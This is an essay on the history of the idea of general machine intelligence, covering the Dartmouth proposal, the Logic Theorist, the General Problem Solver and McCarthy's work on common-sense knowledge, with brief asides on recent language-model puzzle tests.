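# The Ideal of General Machine Intelligence Before the Term AGI: Dartmouth, the General Problem Solver and McCarthy

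## The Dartmouth proposal and what the founders hoped for, 1955 to 1958

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Its name comes from a 1955 funding application in which four American researchers proposed to spend a summer working on the problem at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The field's founders hoped for machines that could handle the range of problems people handle, not just one kind. The term now common for that hope, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), came four decades later, when Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 definition reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

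"General" has meant at least three things, which are easy to confuse. The first is the ambition to cover the whole range of human intellectual ability, whatever present programs can do. The second is a method that works in any domain, so that the same procedure can solve problems in logic, play chess or plan a journey. The third is knowledge that serves any purpose. Someone who knows that the keys are in the coat can use that fact to start the car, lock the house or stop a friend from washing the coat, without having to learn it again for each use.

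Roughly speaking, researchers in the field in 1955 had great ambition, but their programs had almost no generality. A program's generality is the breadth of problems it can take on without anyone rewriting it.

### The proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory.

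The document, dated 31 August 1955, rests on one conjecture: someone could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted machines that could use language, arrive at concepts and abstractions, improve themselves and take on problems "now reserved for humans". They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a summer. They then set out seven aspects of the problem:

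1. Automatic computers, and how to write programs that use them fully.
2. Language, on the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture.
3. Neuron nets, and how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation. Trying every possible answer in order will solve a well-defined problem, but wastefully, so one needs a measure of efficiency.
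5. Self-improvement, which "a truly intelligent machine" would probably carry out.
6. Abstractions, and how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity, on the conjecture that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by some randomness under the guidance of intuition.

The boldest practical claim comes under the first of these headings. According to the proposal, existing computers might lack the speed and memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity"; it was that nobody knew how to write the programs. This fits the conjecture. If every feature of intelligence can be described precisely, and a computer can simulate any machine that someone can describe, then most of the work is finding the descriptions. The proposal gave no estimate of the capacity needed, so the claim was a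 judgement rather than a result.

Their individual plans were more modest. Shannon noted that people discussing mechanised intelligence usually think of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, and proposed starting instead with simple environments and working upward. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. Rochester asked how a machine could show originality. McCarthy planned an artificial language with some of the strengths of English, including the ability to state conjectures and refer to the user's progress on a problem. It would contain notions such as physical object and event, and he hoped a machine could, with its help, learn to play games well "and do other tasks".

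### A phrase that is not there

The phrase "general intelligence" appears nowhere in the proposal, including the individual plans, and "general" appears only in idioms such as "in general". The proposal also does not define intelligence, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The closest thing to a definition is in a mailing list that McCarthy drew up after the summer and that now accompanies the proposal. It describes the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent in a human being, a standard that a program could meet by playing excellent chess and doing nothing else.

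So the breadth has to come from the conjecture, which is weaker than it looks. It claims that for every feature of intelligence, some machine can simulate that feature, but it does not follow that one machine can simulate them all. Separate programs for chess, translation and so on would fully satisfy the 1955 wording. The gap between many machines and one is narrower for computers than for other machinery, since one computer can store all the programs. But something would still have to choose among them and combine their results, and none of the seven headings covers that.

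Correa da Silva (2025) goes further, arguing in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* that the founding programme precludes general intelligence. On this reading, the founders meant to model observable features of intelligent behaviour and test each model against its biological counterpart, which leaves no place for a model fully equivalent to the original. The argument doesn't quite work. Studying intelligence through behaviour restricts only the method, and the scope set by "every aspect" is about as wide as possible. Minsky's plan also called for a machine that behaved well, without any comparison to an animal or a person.

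Brooks takes the opposite view, that AI researchers were all ultimately after general human intelligence, however narrow their results. The evidence fits this better as a description of what the founders hoped. Half a century later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he had hoped for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI" that summer. This is a recollection in vocabulary the proposal does not use, but McCarthy organised the meeting. The proposal therefore supports reading "general" as breadth of ambition. It does not claim that one method would work in every domain, and it contains only a hint, in McCarthy's plan for a language, of knowledge that might serve many purposes.

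### The summer of 1956

The Foundation gave about half of what the four had asked for. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the summer largely from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The project ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August. Only Ray Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. About twenty people came in all, many for a day or less, and between three and eight attended each daily session.

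McCarthy had told the Foundation in May that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations. By 7 August he was asking the others about chess as a common project. Minsky strongly opposed it, Shannon doubted its relevance, and Rochester was willing to join if nothing better came up, but no group project resulted.

Ray Solomonoff's notes also record a disagreement about generality. He wanted a very general system, and thought the way to get one was to work lightly on many problems that people can solve and find out what the problems have in common. He complained of "a great overemphasis of difficulties peculiar to the particular set of problems worked on". Most of the others preferred a limited, well-defined domain, such as checkers for Arthur Samuel of IBM, chess for Alex Bernstein and plane geometry for Minsky. They did not think of this as giving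 up breadth. Minsky wrote that a logic-proving machine he had in mind was meant for much broader classes of problems, though Solomonoff noted in the margin that it looked suitable mainly for well-defined ones. In his summing-up, Solomonoff accepted that the others might arrive at a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems".

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that there was "no real joint work" and no report. People already working on AI continued their existing work, and people working on other things did not take it up. He called the direct scientific result meagre, though perhaps no more so than that of many conferences. The money had arrived in December, when most invitees already had summer plans. In 2006, however, McCarthy mainly blamed the participants' own research agendas, from which they "weren't much deflected".

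McCarthy did credit the meeting with establishing AI as a branch of science, and the name mattered to him. He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers under the modest title *Automata Studies*, and too few of the contributions dealt with making machines behave intelligently, so he meant the term "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast". Hertog (2026), in an anniversary article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, writes that research funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver, but McCarthy remembered nearly the reverse. When he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in spring 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare".

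### The Logic Theorist

McCarthy called Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, the "stars of the show". With J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, they had devised the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in symbolic logic. Moews and Shrager (2026), who have rebuilt two versions of it, write in *Executable Archaeology* that it was not yet running completely on any machine when Newell and Simon arrived, although histories often call it the one working program at Dartmouth. Newell and Simon's 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, specifies the program in a notation that no computer could then execute. They had tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as its components. The first proof by machine came in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer.

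The material was the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive theorems of logic from a few axioms. The Logic Theorist starts from the formula it has to prove and works backward, by three methods:

- Substitution. The program looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables. Take (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p, where ⊃ means "implies" and ~ means "not". One axiom is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, with ∨ for "or". Put ~p for p and it becomes (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p. Since *Principia* defines p ⊃ q as ~p ∨ q, this is the target.
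- Detachment. To prove q, the program finds a known theorem of the form p ⊃ q and takes p as a new subproblem.
- Chaining. To prove p ⊃ r, it finds a known p ⊃ q and takes q ⊃ r as the subproblem, or the other way about.

Each subproblem can generate more, so the search needs a limit. The 1956 version stops opening new subproblems after about fifty attempts at substitution. The methods are heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. On the JOHNNIAC, the program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. For each proof, it could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove. It found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's for one theorem. Its creators explained that one of the theorems it failed to prove could never be proved by these methods.

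Moews ran the 1956 version, probably for the first time on a computer, and found that the published listing also had faults that people had missed when simulating it by hand. One routine looped forever when replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable.

The Logic Theorist was narrow because it handled only formulas from one small branch of logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon cared about it because they saw working backward through subproblems, guided by heuristics, as a model of how people solve problems, including problems outside logic.

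### The predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which is why the predictions usually carry the later date. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions, and the two men told its practitioners that they had so far dealt only with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that most of executives' decisions are not like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, in their example, "is searching for words, not numbers".

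Simon announced that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that within "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives long extracts. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, treats Simon's prediction as a definition of general intelligence. Simon and Newell did not offer it as one, but it does supply a measure of breadth, which the Dartmouth proposal lacks. One could count the kinds of problem people have worked on and ask how many of them machines can handle.

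That claim had no date, but four narrower predictions were supposed to come true within ten years, by late 1967. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. It would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or qualitative descriptions of them. Chess, theorems and music were the advanced activities that Shannon had proposed to leave for later.

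Chess took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. The match was not for the official title. Deep Blue was also vastly more powerful than any machine of the 1950s, so for chess at least, computing capacity had been more of an obstacle than the Dartmouth proposal suggested. That autumn, Sullivan (1997) reviewed the other three predictions in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. The closest match to the second was a program at Argonne National Laboratory, which in 1996 settled a question in algebra that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s, though the program had only proved the theorem, not discovered it. Sullivan had no candidate for the music prediction, and found the one about psychology hard to score because it concerned "most theories" in a very diverse field.

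Psychologists and mathematicians criticized the address heavily before the deadline had passed, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's book chapter on Simon. *Letter to the Editor*, in the same journal, offered would-be prophets a single principle: "Never make negative predictions." Simon never withdrew his forecasts. Asked about the chess forecast in 1998, he replied, in an exchange posted by Rapaport and Simon (1998), that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. His claim is hard to accept on the dates, because the chess forecast came true thirty years late and the theorem forecast had only a partial match after nearly as long.

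Simon's 1957 evidence also bears on the undated claim. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and each one he listed did one thing. One told the letter O from A, one designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, one composed in the manner of Palestrina, and the Logic Theorist proved theorems. Adding programs to such a list widens the range of problems that machines can collectively handle, but leaves each program as narrow as before. By then, Newell, Shaw and Simon had begun work on the General Problem Solver, in which they tried to separate the method of solving a problem from its subject matter.

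## The General Problem Solver, 1957 to 1969

Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It kept the Logic Theorist's method of working through subproblems but was meant to solve problems outside logic as well. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of it. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) called the program general because of its "factorization of problem-solving heuristics from subject matter". One part of GPS held the method and another held the facts about logic or algebra, so in principle only the facts had to be changed for a new subject.

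"General" here therefore means one method for many subjects, not the ability to do whatever people can do. However, GPS's creators had some hope that it might manage everyday common sense thinking.

### How it works

GPS accepts any problem stated in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in a proof they are formulas and rules of inference. Even writing a program can be stated this way, with the contents of the computer's memory as objects and the computer's instructions as operators.

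The main heuristic is means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal and then looks for an action that reduces the difference. Newell and colleagues illustrated it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can change. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know he needs one, so he has to telephone.

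GPS does this with three types of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform** object a into object b. GPS compares the two. If they match, it has finished. Otherwise it picks the most important difference, sets up a goal of reducing it, and then sets up a new goal of transforming the result into b.
- **Reduce** a difference between a and b. GPS looks in a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that affect it, picks an operator and sets up a goal of applying it.
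- **Apply** an operator to a. If a has the form that the operator requires, GPS applies it and gets a new object. If not, it sets up a goal of transforming a into that form.

Since each type of goal can create subgoals of the other types, a single problem grows into a tree of subgoals. GPS limits the tree's growth in two ways. It ranks differences by difficulty and works on the hardest first, even if doing so introduces easier ones. It also evaluates each goal before pursuing it, and rejects the goal if the new difference is no easier than the one it was already trying to remove.

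In logic, GPS ranks a missing letter first, then a surplus letter, then the number of times a letter occurs. Next come "not" signs, connectives such as "and" and "or", grouping, and the order of the parts. GPS therefore corrects the letters in a formula first and their order last.

### What the user had to supply

The method contained no facts about any subject, so for each new one somebody had to define the objects, operators and differences, rank the differences, and build the table linking them to operators. The 1959 paper presents this as filling in definitions. Its second example is a trigonometric identity, (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, which GPS proves in 33 goals with almost the same differences as in logic.

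This was harder in practice, as *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) showed. Newell and his colleagues had worked through the trigonometry by hand but had not yet run it on GPS. The version he described had two complete subjects, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The general core took up 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part 2,100 and the puzzle 900. For some runs on the puzzle, Newell even replaced the top level of the core with a special one, to imitate people who moved physical pieces and so could see only the current position.

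The logic part had eighteen entries, including routines for reading, printing and comparing formulas. Adding a subject still took "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Newell chose trigonometry as his example because it was so close to logic that adding it would almost certainly be easy. He expected chess or most puzzles to be much harder to add. The GPS of 1963 was therefore a partial success at handling new subjects without being rewritten. Its core could stay mostly unchanged, but someone who understood that core had to write new code for each subject.

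### A logic problem, step by step

Newell and Simon's *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961) sets the program's trace beside the words of a student who thought aloud while working on the same problem. The task is to turn (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q·P), where the dot means "and". There are twelve rules, of which these three matter at the start:

- Rule 6: A ⊃ B may become ~A ∨ B, or the reverse.
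- Rule 7: (A ∨ B)·(A ∨ C) may become A ∨ (B·C), or the reverse.
- Rule 8: from A·B one may keep A alone, or B alone.

GPS went as follows:

1. The letter R occurs in the starting formula and not in the target, so GPS set up the goal of deleting R.
2. The table led to rule 8. Keeping the left half gave R ⊃ ~P, which lacks Q. Adding a letter ranks as harder than deleting one, so GPS rejected the goal of adding Q.
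3. Keeping the right half gave ~R ⊃ Q, which lacks P. GPS rejected the goal of adding P too.
4. It turned to rule 7, which could merge two occurrences of R into one but needs "or" in both halves. Rule 6 on the left half gave (~R ∨ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q).
5. Rule 6 on the right half gave (~R ∨ ~P)·(R ∨ Q). Rule 7 still did not fit, since one R has a "not" sign and the other doesn't.
6. To change that sign GPS applied rule 6 to the right half again, which simply restored the formula of step 4. It made no check for repeats, numbered the formula as a new one and tried rule 7 on it. It then rejected the goal of changing the connective, and ran out of things to try.

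The 1963 version had a routine that compared each new formula with the existing ones.

The student also began with rule 8, and gave it up because it would eliminate P or Q. He then used rule 6 on both halves in order to apply rule 7, found one R with the wrong sign, went back to changing only the left half, saw that the remaining "implies" blocked rule 7, and got lost. The order of his ideas closely matches that of GPS. Unlike GPS, however, he dismissed rule 8 without writing out the results, treated both halves at once, and remarked that he should have changed only one of them. GPS had no equivalent of such second thoughts.

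GPS's match with the record of one student's first few minutes shows that a program of this kind can reproduce a stretch of human problem solving, including a dead end. It is weak evidence for a theory of human thinking, because the record is so short and comes from one person, and because Newell, Shaw and Simon had built GPS to describe such records. A match with a subject unlike those the program was modelled on would be stronger evidence.

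The trace also shows a flaw in always taking the hardest difference first. Rule 8 was the right start, because the solution needs both halves as separate formulas, which a further rule can then chain together through R. But GPS tested each half alone, found a letter missing and backtracked. The 1959 paper solves the same problem by adding a second heuristic, planning. GPS removes connectives and order, so that the start becomes (PR)(QR) and the target (PQ), solves this simpler problem, and uses the solution as an outline. The first outline failed when GPS filled in the details. The second, which was to take the left half, take the right half and chain them, worked. The whole solution took 25 goals.

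Planning helps because search grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five options at each step, finding a six-step solution can require searching 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, while solving two separate three-step problems requires at most 2 × 5³ = 250. The pieces of the outline may not fit the original problem, however, and time spent on bad outlines is lost.

### Eleven tasks

Despite its name, GPS had solved only three kinds of problem by the mid-1960s. George Ernst, a doctoral student of Newell's, set out to widen the range. Ernst and Newell reported the work in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) and at book length in *GPS* (1969). They distinguished a program's generality from its power, which is how well it does on the problems it accepts. They tried to increase generality while holding power fixed, so they wanted GPS to solve more kinds of problem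 but not harder ones.

They gave GPS eleven tasks: missionaries and cannibals, symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi, a proof in first-order logic, a father and two sons crossing a river, a monkey trying to reach bananas (which McCarthy had posed in a 1963 memo), a three-coin puzzle, parsing a sentence, the bridges of Königsberg, measuring water with jugs, and continuing a series of letters. This was a remarkable range for a 1960s program. Its success depended heavily on whether the differences between the current state and the goal gave it any guidance.

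In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPS solved it for four disks without a wrong move. The puzzle suits means-ends analysis well. If the differences are the positions of the disks, and the largest disk ranks as hardest, GPS first tries to move the largest disk, finds smaller disks in the way, and sets up subgoals to clear them. This produces the standard fifteen-move solution.

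GPS solved the water jug problem largely by luck. The task was to get two gallons into a five-gallon jug, using that jug, an eight-gallon jug and a tap. The solution is to fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, fill it again and pour until the large one is full, which leaves two gallons in the small jug. The difference between the five gallons in the jug and the two required does not suggest any of these steps, so such differences did little to direct the search.

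The Königsberg bridge puzzle asks for a walk that crosses each of the old city's seven bridges exactly once. Euler showed in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. Every piece of land that is neither the start nor the end of the walk needs an even number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four pieces have an odd number. GPS could try walks, but it couldn't determine that every walk must fail, because that takes reasoning about the puzzle as a whole, and GPS had operators only for crossing bridges.

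Representing objects in memory was a separate problem. A chessboard filled 1,000 memory locations, while a logic formula in the 1963 version took about 30. That version had about 16,000 locations of working space in total, enough for sixteen boards and nothing else. Because GPS kept the objects it generated, it couldn't get far in chess with so little memory.

The most awkward result was in logic, GPS's first and best subject. To fit eleven tasks into one scheme, Ernst and Newell had simplified the differences that the program could detect, and the new GPS failed on many logic problems that earlier versions had solved. So they did not quite hold power fixed, because they gained some of the added breadth by giving up ability in logic.

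In 2025 researchers again used Tower of Hanoi and river crossing puzzles, this time to test language models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models trained to reason at length before answering dropped to zero accuracy once the puzzles passed a certain size, even when the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that a full list of moves outgrows the permitted length of an answer (n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen take 32,767) and that some of the river crossings had no solution. He was right about the river crossings, but the evidence on Tower of Hanoi was mixed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), still saw failures at around eight disks when models worked in stages. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving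 a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), then solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error by choosing each move through a vote among separate model calls. In late 2026 the original result stands, at most, as a finding about how reliably the models of early 2025 wrote out long sequences unaided, not as a limit on what systems built from language models can solve.

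### Generality against power

The loss in logic fits a pattern Newell described with the term "weak methods". A weak method needs very little information about a problem, so it applies to almost any problem but has little to guide its search. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, put means-ends analysis in this class and contrasted it with linear programming, a technique for finding the best allocation of resources when all the relations are linear. Linear programming may take a lot of computation, but every step leads toward the answer and the search never branches. It doesn't work on problems that lack the required structure, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, which call for heuristics instead.

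How much this matters depends on the size of the problems. In *Automatic Problem Solving*, Sacerdoti judged weak methods "quite general" but insufficient in practice for problems of any significant complexity. The four-disk and two-jug puzzles are well below that level. One remedy is to add knowledge of the subject, and the 1959 paper already said that GPS would have to learn rules such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines". But a rule like that is useless outside trigonometry. If a program's power comes mostly from such rules, its general core may contribute only a small part of that power.

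This tendency has exceptions. Planning made GPS stronger in logic without tying the method to logic, so a better general method can increase power without reducing breadth. But the eleven tasks suggest that such gains were hard to achieve, and that researchers who wanted strong results quickly had good reason to pick one subject. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the field as proceeding largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements.

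### McCarthy's verdict and the physical symbol system

McCarthy (1986) wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that GPS was unsuccessful as a general problem solver because problems do not generally take the form of transforming one expression into another by permitted rules, and because most of the knowledge people need to solve problems and achieve goals is hard to express as such rules. He added that Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success might have come true if GPS had been really general.

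His first reason is only partly convincing. With enough effort, one can force many problems into GPS's form, as Ernst and Newell did for eleven. But someone who already understood the puzzle had to decide what would count as an object, which differences mattered and which was hardest, and in the Tower of Hanoi, ranking the differences by difficulty is most of the solution.

The second reason is more fundamental. GPS's method applied to many subjects, but the program could use each piece of knowledge for only one purpose. In the example of the father and the nursery school, GPS could use a table entry linking distance to cars only to choose a car when the goal was to reduce a distance. Someone who knows that cars carry people from place to place can also infer from an empty driveway that the neighbours are out, but GPS had no way to use the entry for that inference.

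McCarthy also credited GPS with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. Newell and Simon likewise described it in their 1975 lecture as perhaps the first of a series of programs that separated general problem-solving mechanisms from the requirements of particular tasks.

By then they had shifted their claim of generality from GPS, or any other single program, to a class of machines. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns called symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The expressions can stand for things, including the machine's own processes, which it can then carry out. An ordinary computer with a suitable program qualifies. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means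 for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

Unlike the Dartmouth proposal, the lecture defines its term. General intelligent action has "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action," meaning that in any real situation the system can act in ways that serve its ends and fit its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The definition requires a breadth of ability comparable to that of people, so a system that only plays chess does not meet it.

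GPS's failure alone does not refute the hypothesis, which holds that some organisation of symbols will work but does not specify which one. Newell and Simon insisted that it was an empirical claim and might be false. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they cited scores of programs that each showed some intelligence in one domain, and the lack of a known limit. But, as with the Dartmouth conjecture, many programs with one skill each do not amount to one system of human scope, which the definition requires.

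They had come some way toward McCarthy's position on the role of knowledge before he published it. They noted that chess masters seem to recognise about 50,000 patterns, and that a program that matched human experts would probably need very large stores of information about its subject. They also admitted that how a system finds a suitable representation for a new problem was still an open question. Their example, which resembles the Königsberg bridges problem, is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 tiles of two squares each. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But both missing corners have the same colour and every tile covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done.

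According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell concentrated more and more on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and its contemporaries from growing into a wholly general theory of the mind. This work led to Soar, which he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. They presented it in 1987 as "an architecture for general intelligence". Soar stores what it knows as rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When the rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal to decide, then saves the result as a new rule so that it need not repeat the search in similar cases. This partly addresses the trade-off between generality and power, since the method stays general while specialised knowledge builds up with use. McCarthy described Soar as Newell's candidate at the time for a general way to represent problems. He noted that its states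 need not be expressions, which removes one restriction he had objected to in GPS, but he still considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

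## McCarthy on generality, 1958 to 1987

Newell and Simon looked for generality in the method of solving problems. McCarthy looked for it in knowledge that could serve any purpose.

### The Advice Taker

Part of the stimulus was Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position, such as the number of kings on each side. In a draft from April 1986, McCarthy described a trap that no such weights could represent. One king can sometimes hold back two of the opponent's single men. The king's side then has an extra piece on the rest of the board and can win by even exchanges. The program could not search far enough ahead to detect the trap, and weights that always led it to free the two men would probably cause mistakes elsewhere. Someone had to rewrite the program to make it account for the trap, whereas a human player can be warned in a sentence.

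*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program that could take such a warning, called the Advice Taker. McCarthy had presented it at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. Users would improve it by making statements to it, and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked or what it already knew. Its heuristics would also be sentences, so users could add to them in the same way, whereas the Logic Theorist's heuristics were part of its code. McCarthy's guiding idea was that a program can learn only what it can be told. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew.

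McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. The program has facts such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and at(airport, county). It also has rules that one can walk between two points in a walkable area and drive between two points in a drivable one. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. From these and the goal, want(at(I, airport)), the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will work, and so carry out the first step, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

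Only the goal and the man's present position are specific to the trip. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to supply the sentence "one can drive from home to the airport", because n known places would require n(n − 1)/2 such sentences, and people plainly don't keep them all in memory.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He said the conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the example ignored time. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few it needed, a question McCarthy had largely put off to a later paper. McCarthy replied that the example was a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not a practical problem. He believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this level of complexity, and that solving them would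 make it easy to add more complexity.

McCarthy's later work mostly supports Bar-Hillel's side of this disagreement. Each time McCarthy made his examples more realistic, he ran into new conceptual difficulties. He never built the Advice Taker himself, because he wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic first, and he was still working on that in 1986.

### A lecture published sixteen years late

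McCarthy received the Turing Award, the main prize of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in 1971, and gave a lecture called "Generality in Artificial Intelligence". He could not put his thoughts into satisfactory written form, and did not publish the lecture. Beebe's bibliography in *ACM Turing Awards* (2026) shows that all the other lectures from the award's first two decades were published in the same year as the award or the year after.

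McCarthy wrote the text that now carries the title as a postscript in 1986, and the ACM printed it in 1987. It was meant to keep the flavour of the original while commenting on the fifteen years since. It is good evidence of what he thought in 1986, but it relies too heavily on later ideas to be good evidence of what he told his audience in 1971.

The award citation, as given on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *John McCarthy* page, has a different title for the lecture, "The Present State of Research on Artificial Intelligence". It describes this as a topic covering the area in which McCarthy had won recognition, which reads like an announcement written before the lecture. He most likely changed the title or the subject afterwards. The citation's title suggests a review of previous work, and in 1986 McCarthy regretted that he had attempted something new instead.

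### One fact, many uses

McCarthy described two symptoms of the lack of generality in AI programs. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with the data structures, and nobody knew how to make a database of common sense facts that any program could use. Such a database would cover what happens when a robot moves objects, what people can be expected to know about their families, and how buying and selling work. He considered finding a language for such facts the key problem of generality in AI.

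The missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which GPS had solved, shows why programs need facts that a problem's wording leaves out. In McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), the search is trivial. Recording only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the first bank gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible states. The hard part is getting from the English wording to that representation, and even the fact that boats can cross rivers is missing from the wording. McCarthy wanted a program that would read the puzzle in English, supply the missing facts, solve it, defend its answer and cope with modified versions.

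A fact can serve many purposes if it is stated declaratively, that is, independently of any use. McCarthy's example was that two objects make a noise when they collide. One can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise or to explain silence. Someone who hears brakes squeal but no crash can conclude that the cars did not collide. The 1986 draft adds designing a telephone bell. An entry in GPS's table linking noise to collisions would have covered only making a noise.

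### Friedberg's learning machine

Programs are a completely general way to represent behaviour, since a program can be written for anything a computer can do. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM tried to use this generality for learning. His system made random changes to a program, tested the result, and protected instructions from further change if they had taken part in successful runs. According to McCarthy, it learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. He added that Simon had shown the method to be worse than testing each program thoroughly and scrapping any that wasn't perfect, though McCarthy's reference for this claim reads "Still unsubstantiated rumor".

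McCarthy thought that programs were a general way to represent behaviour but that the method of changing them was very special. A small change in the idea behind a behaviour usually requires more than a small change in the program's text, especially in machine code. In 1958 he had compared changing programs this way to making random changes in a set of blueprints for a human being, which would usually produce a wart or parts that failed to meet. He thought small changes in behaviour more often correspond to small changes in beliefs about the world, so a program should hold its beliefs explicitly, where someone can change them one at a time.

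Since 2025, systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have made program search productive by using a language model to propose changes to programs. These changes are far more likely to be sensible than random ones.

### Why canning works

The designer of a program that holds its facts as sentences has to decide how much the sentences can express. The simplest language allows only statements about named things, such as on(Block1, Block2). The programming language Prolog also allows rules with variables. Full first-order logic adds unrestricted use of the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". Each more expressive language makes the search for conclusions harder to control.

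McCarthy used canned food to argue that the price is worth paying. A container is sterile if it is sealed and every bacterium in it is dead. Suppose a program also knows that heating a container heats everything inside it, and that a heated bacterium dies. It can then reason as follows:

1. Let b be any bacterium in a sealed container that someone has heated.
2. Since b is in the container, b has been heated, and so b is dead.
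3. The argument assumed nothing about b except that it was a bacterium in the container. So every bacterium in the container is dead.
4. The container is sealed, so it is sterile.

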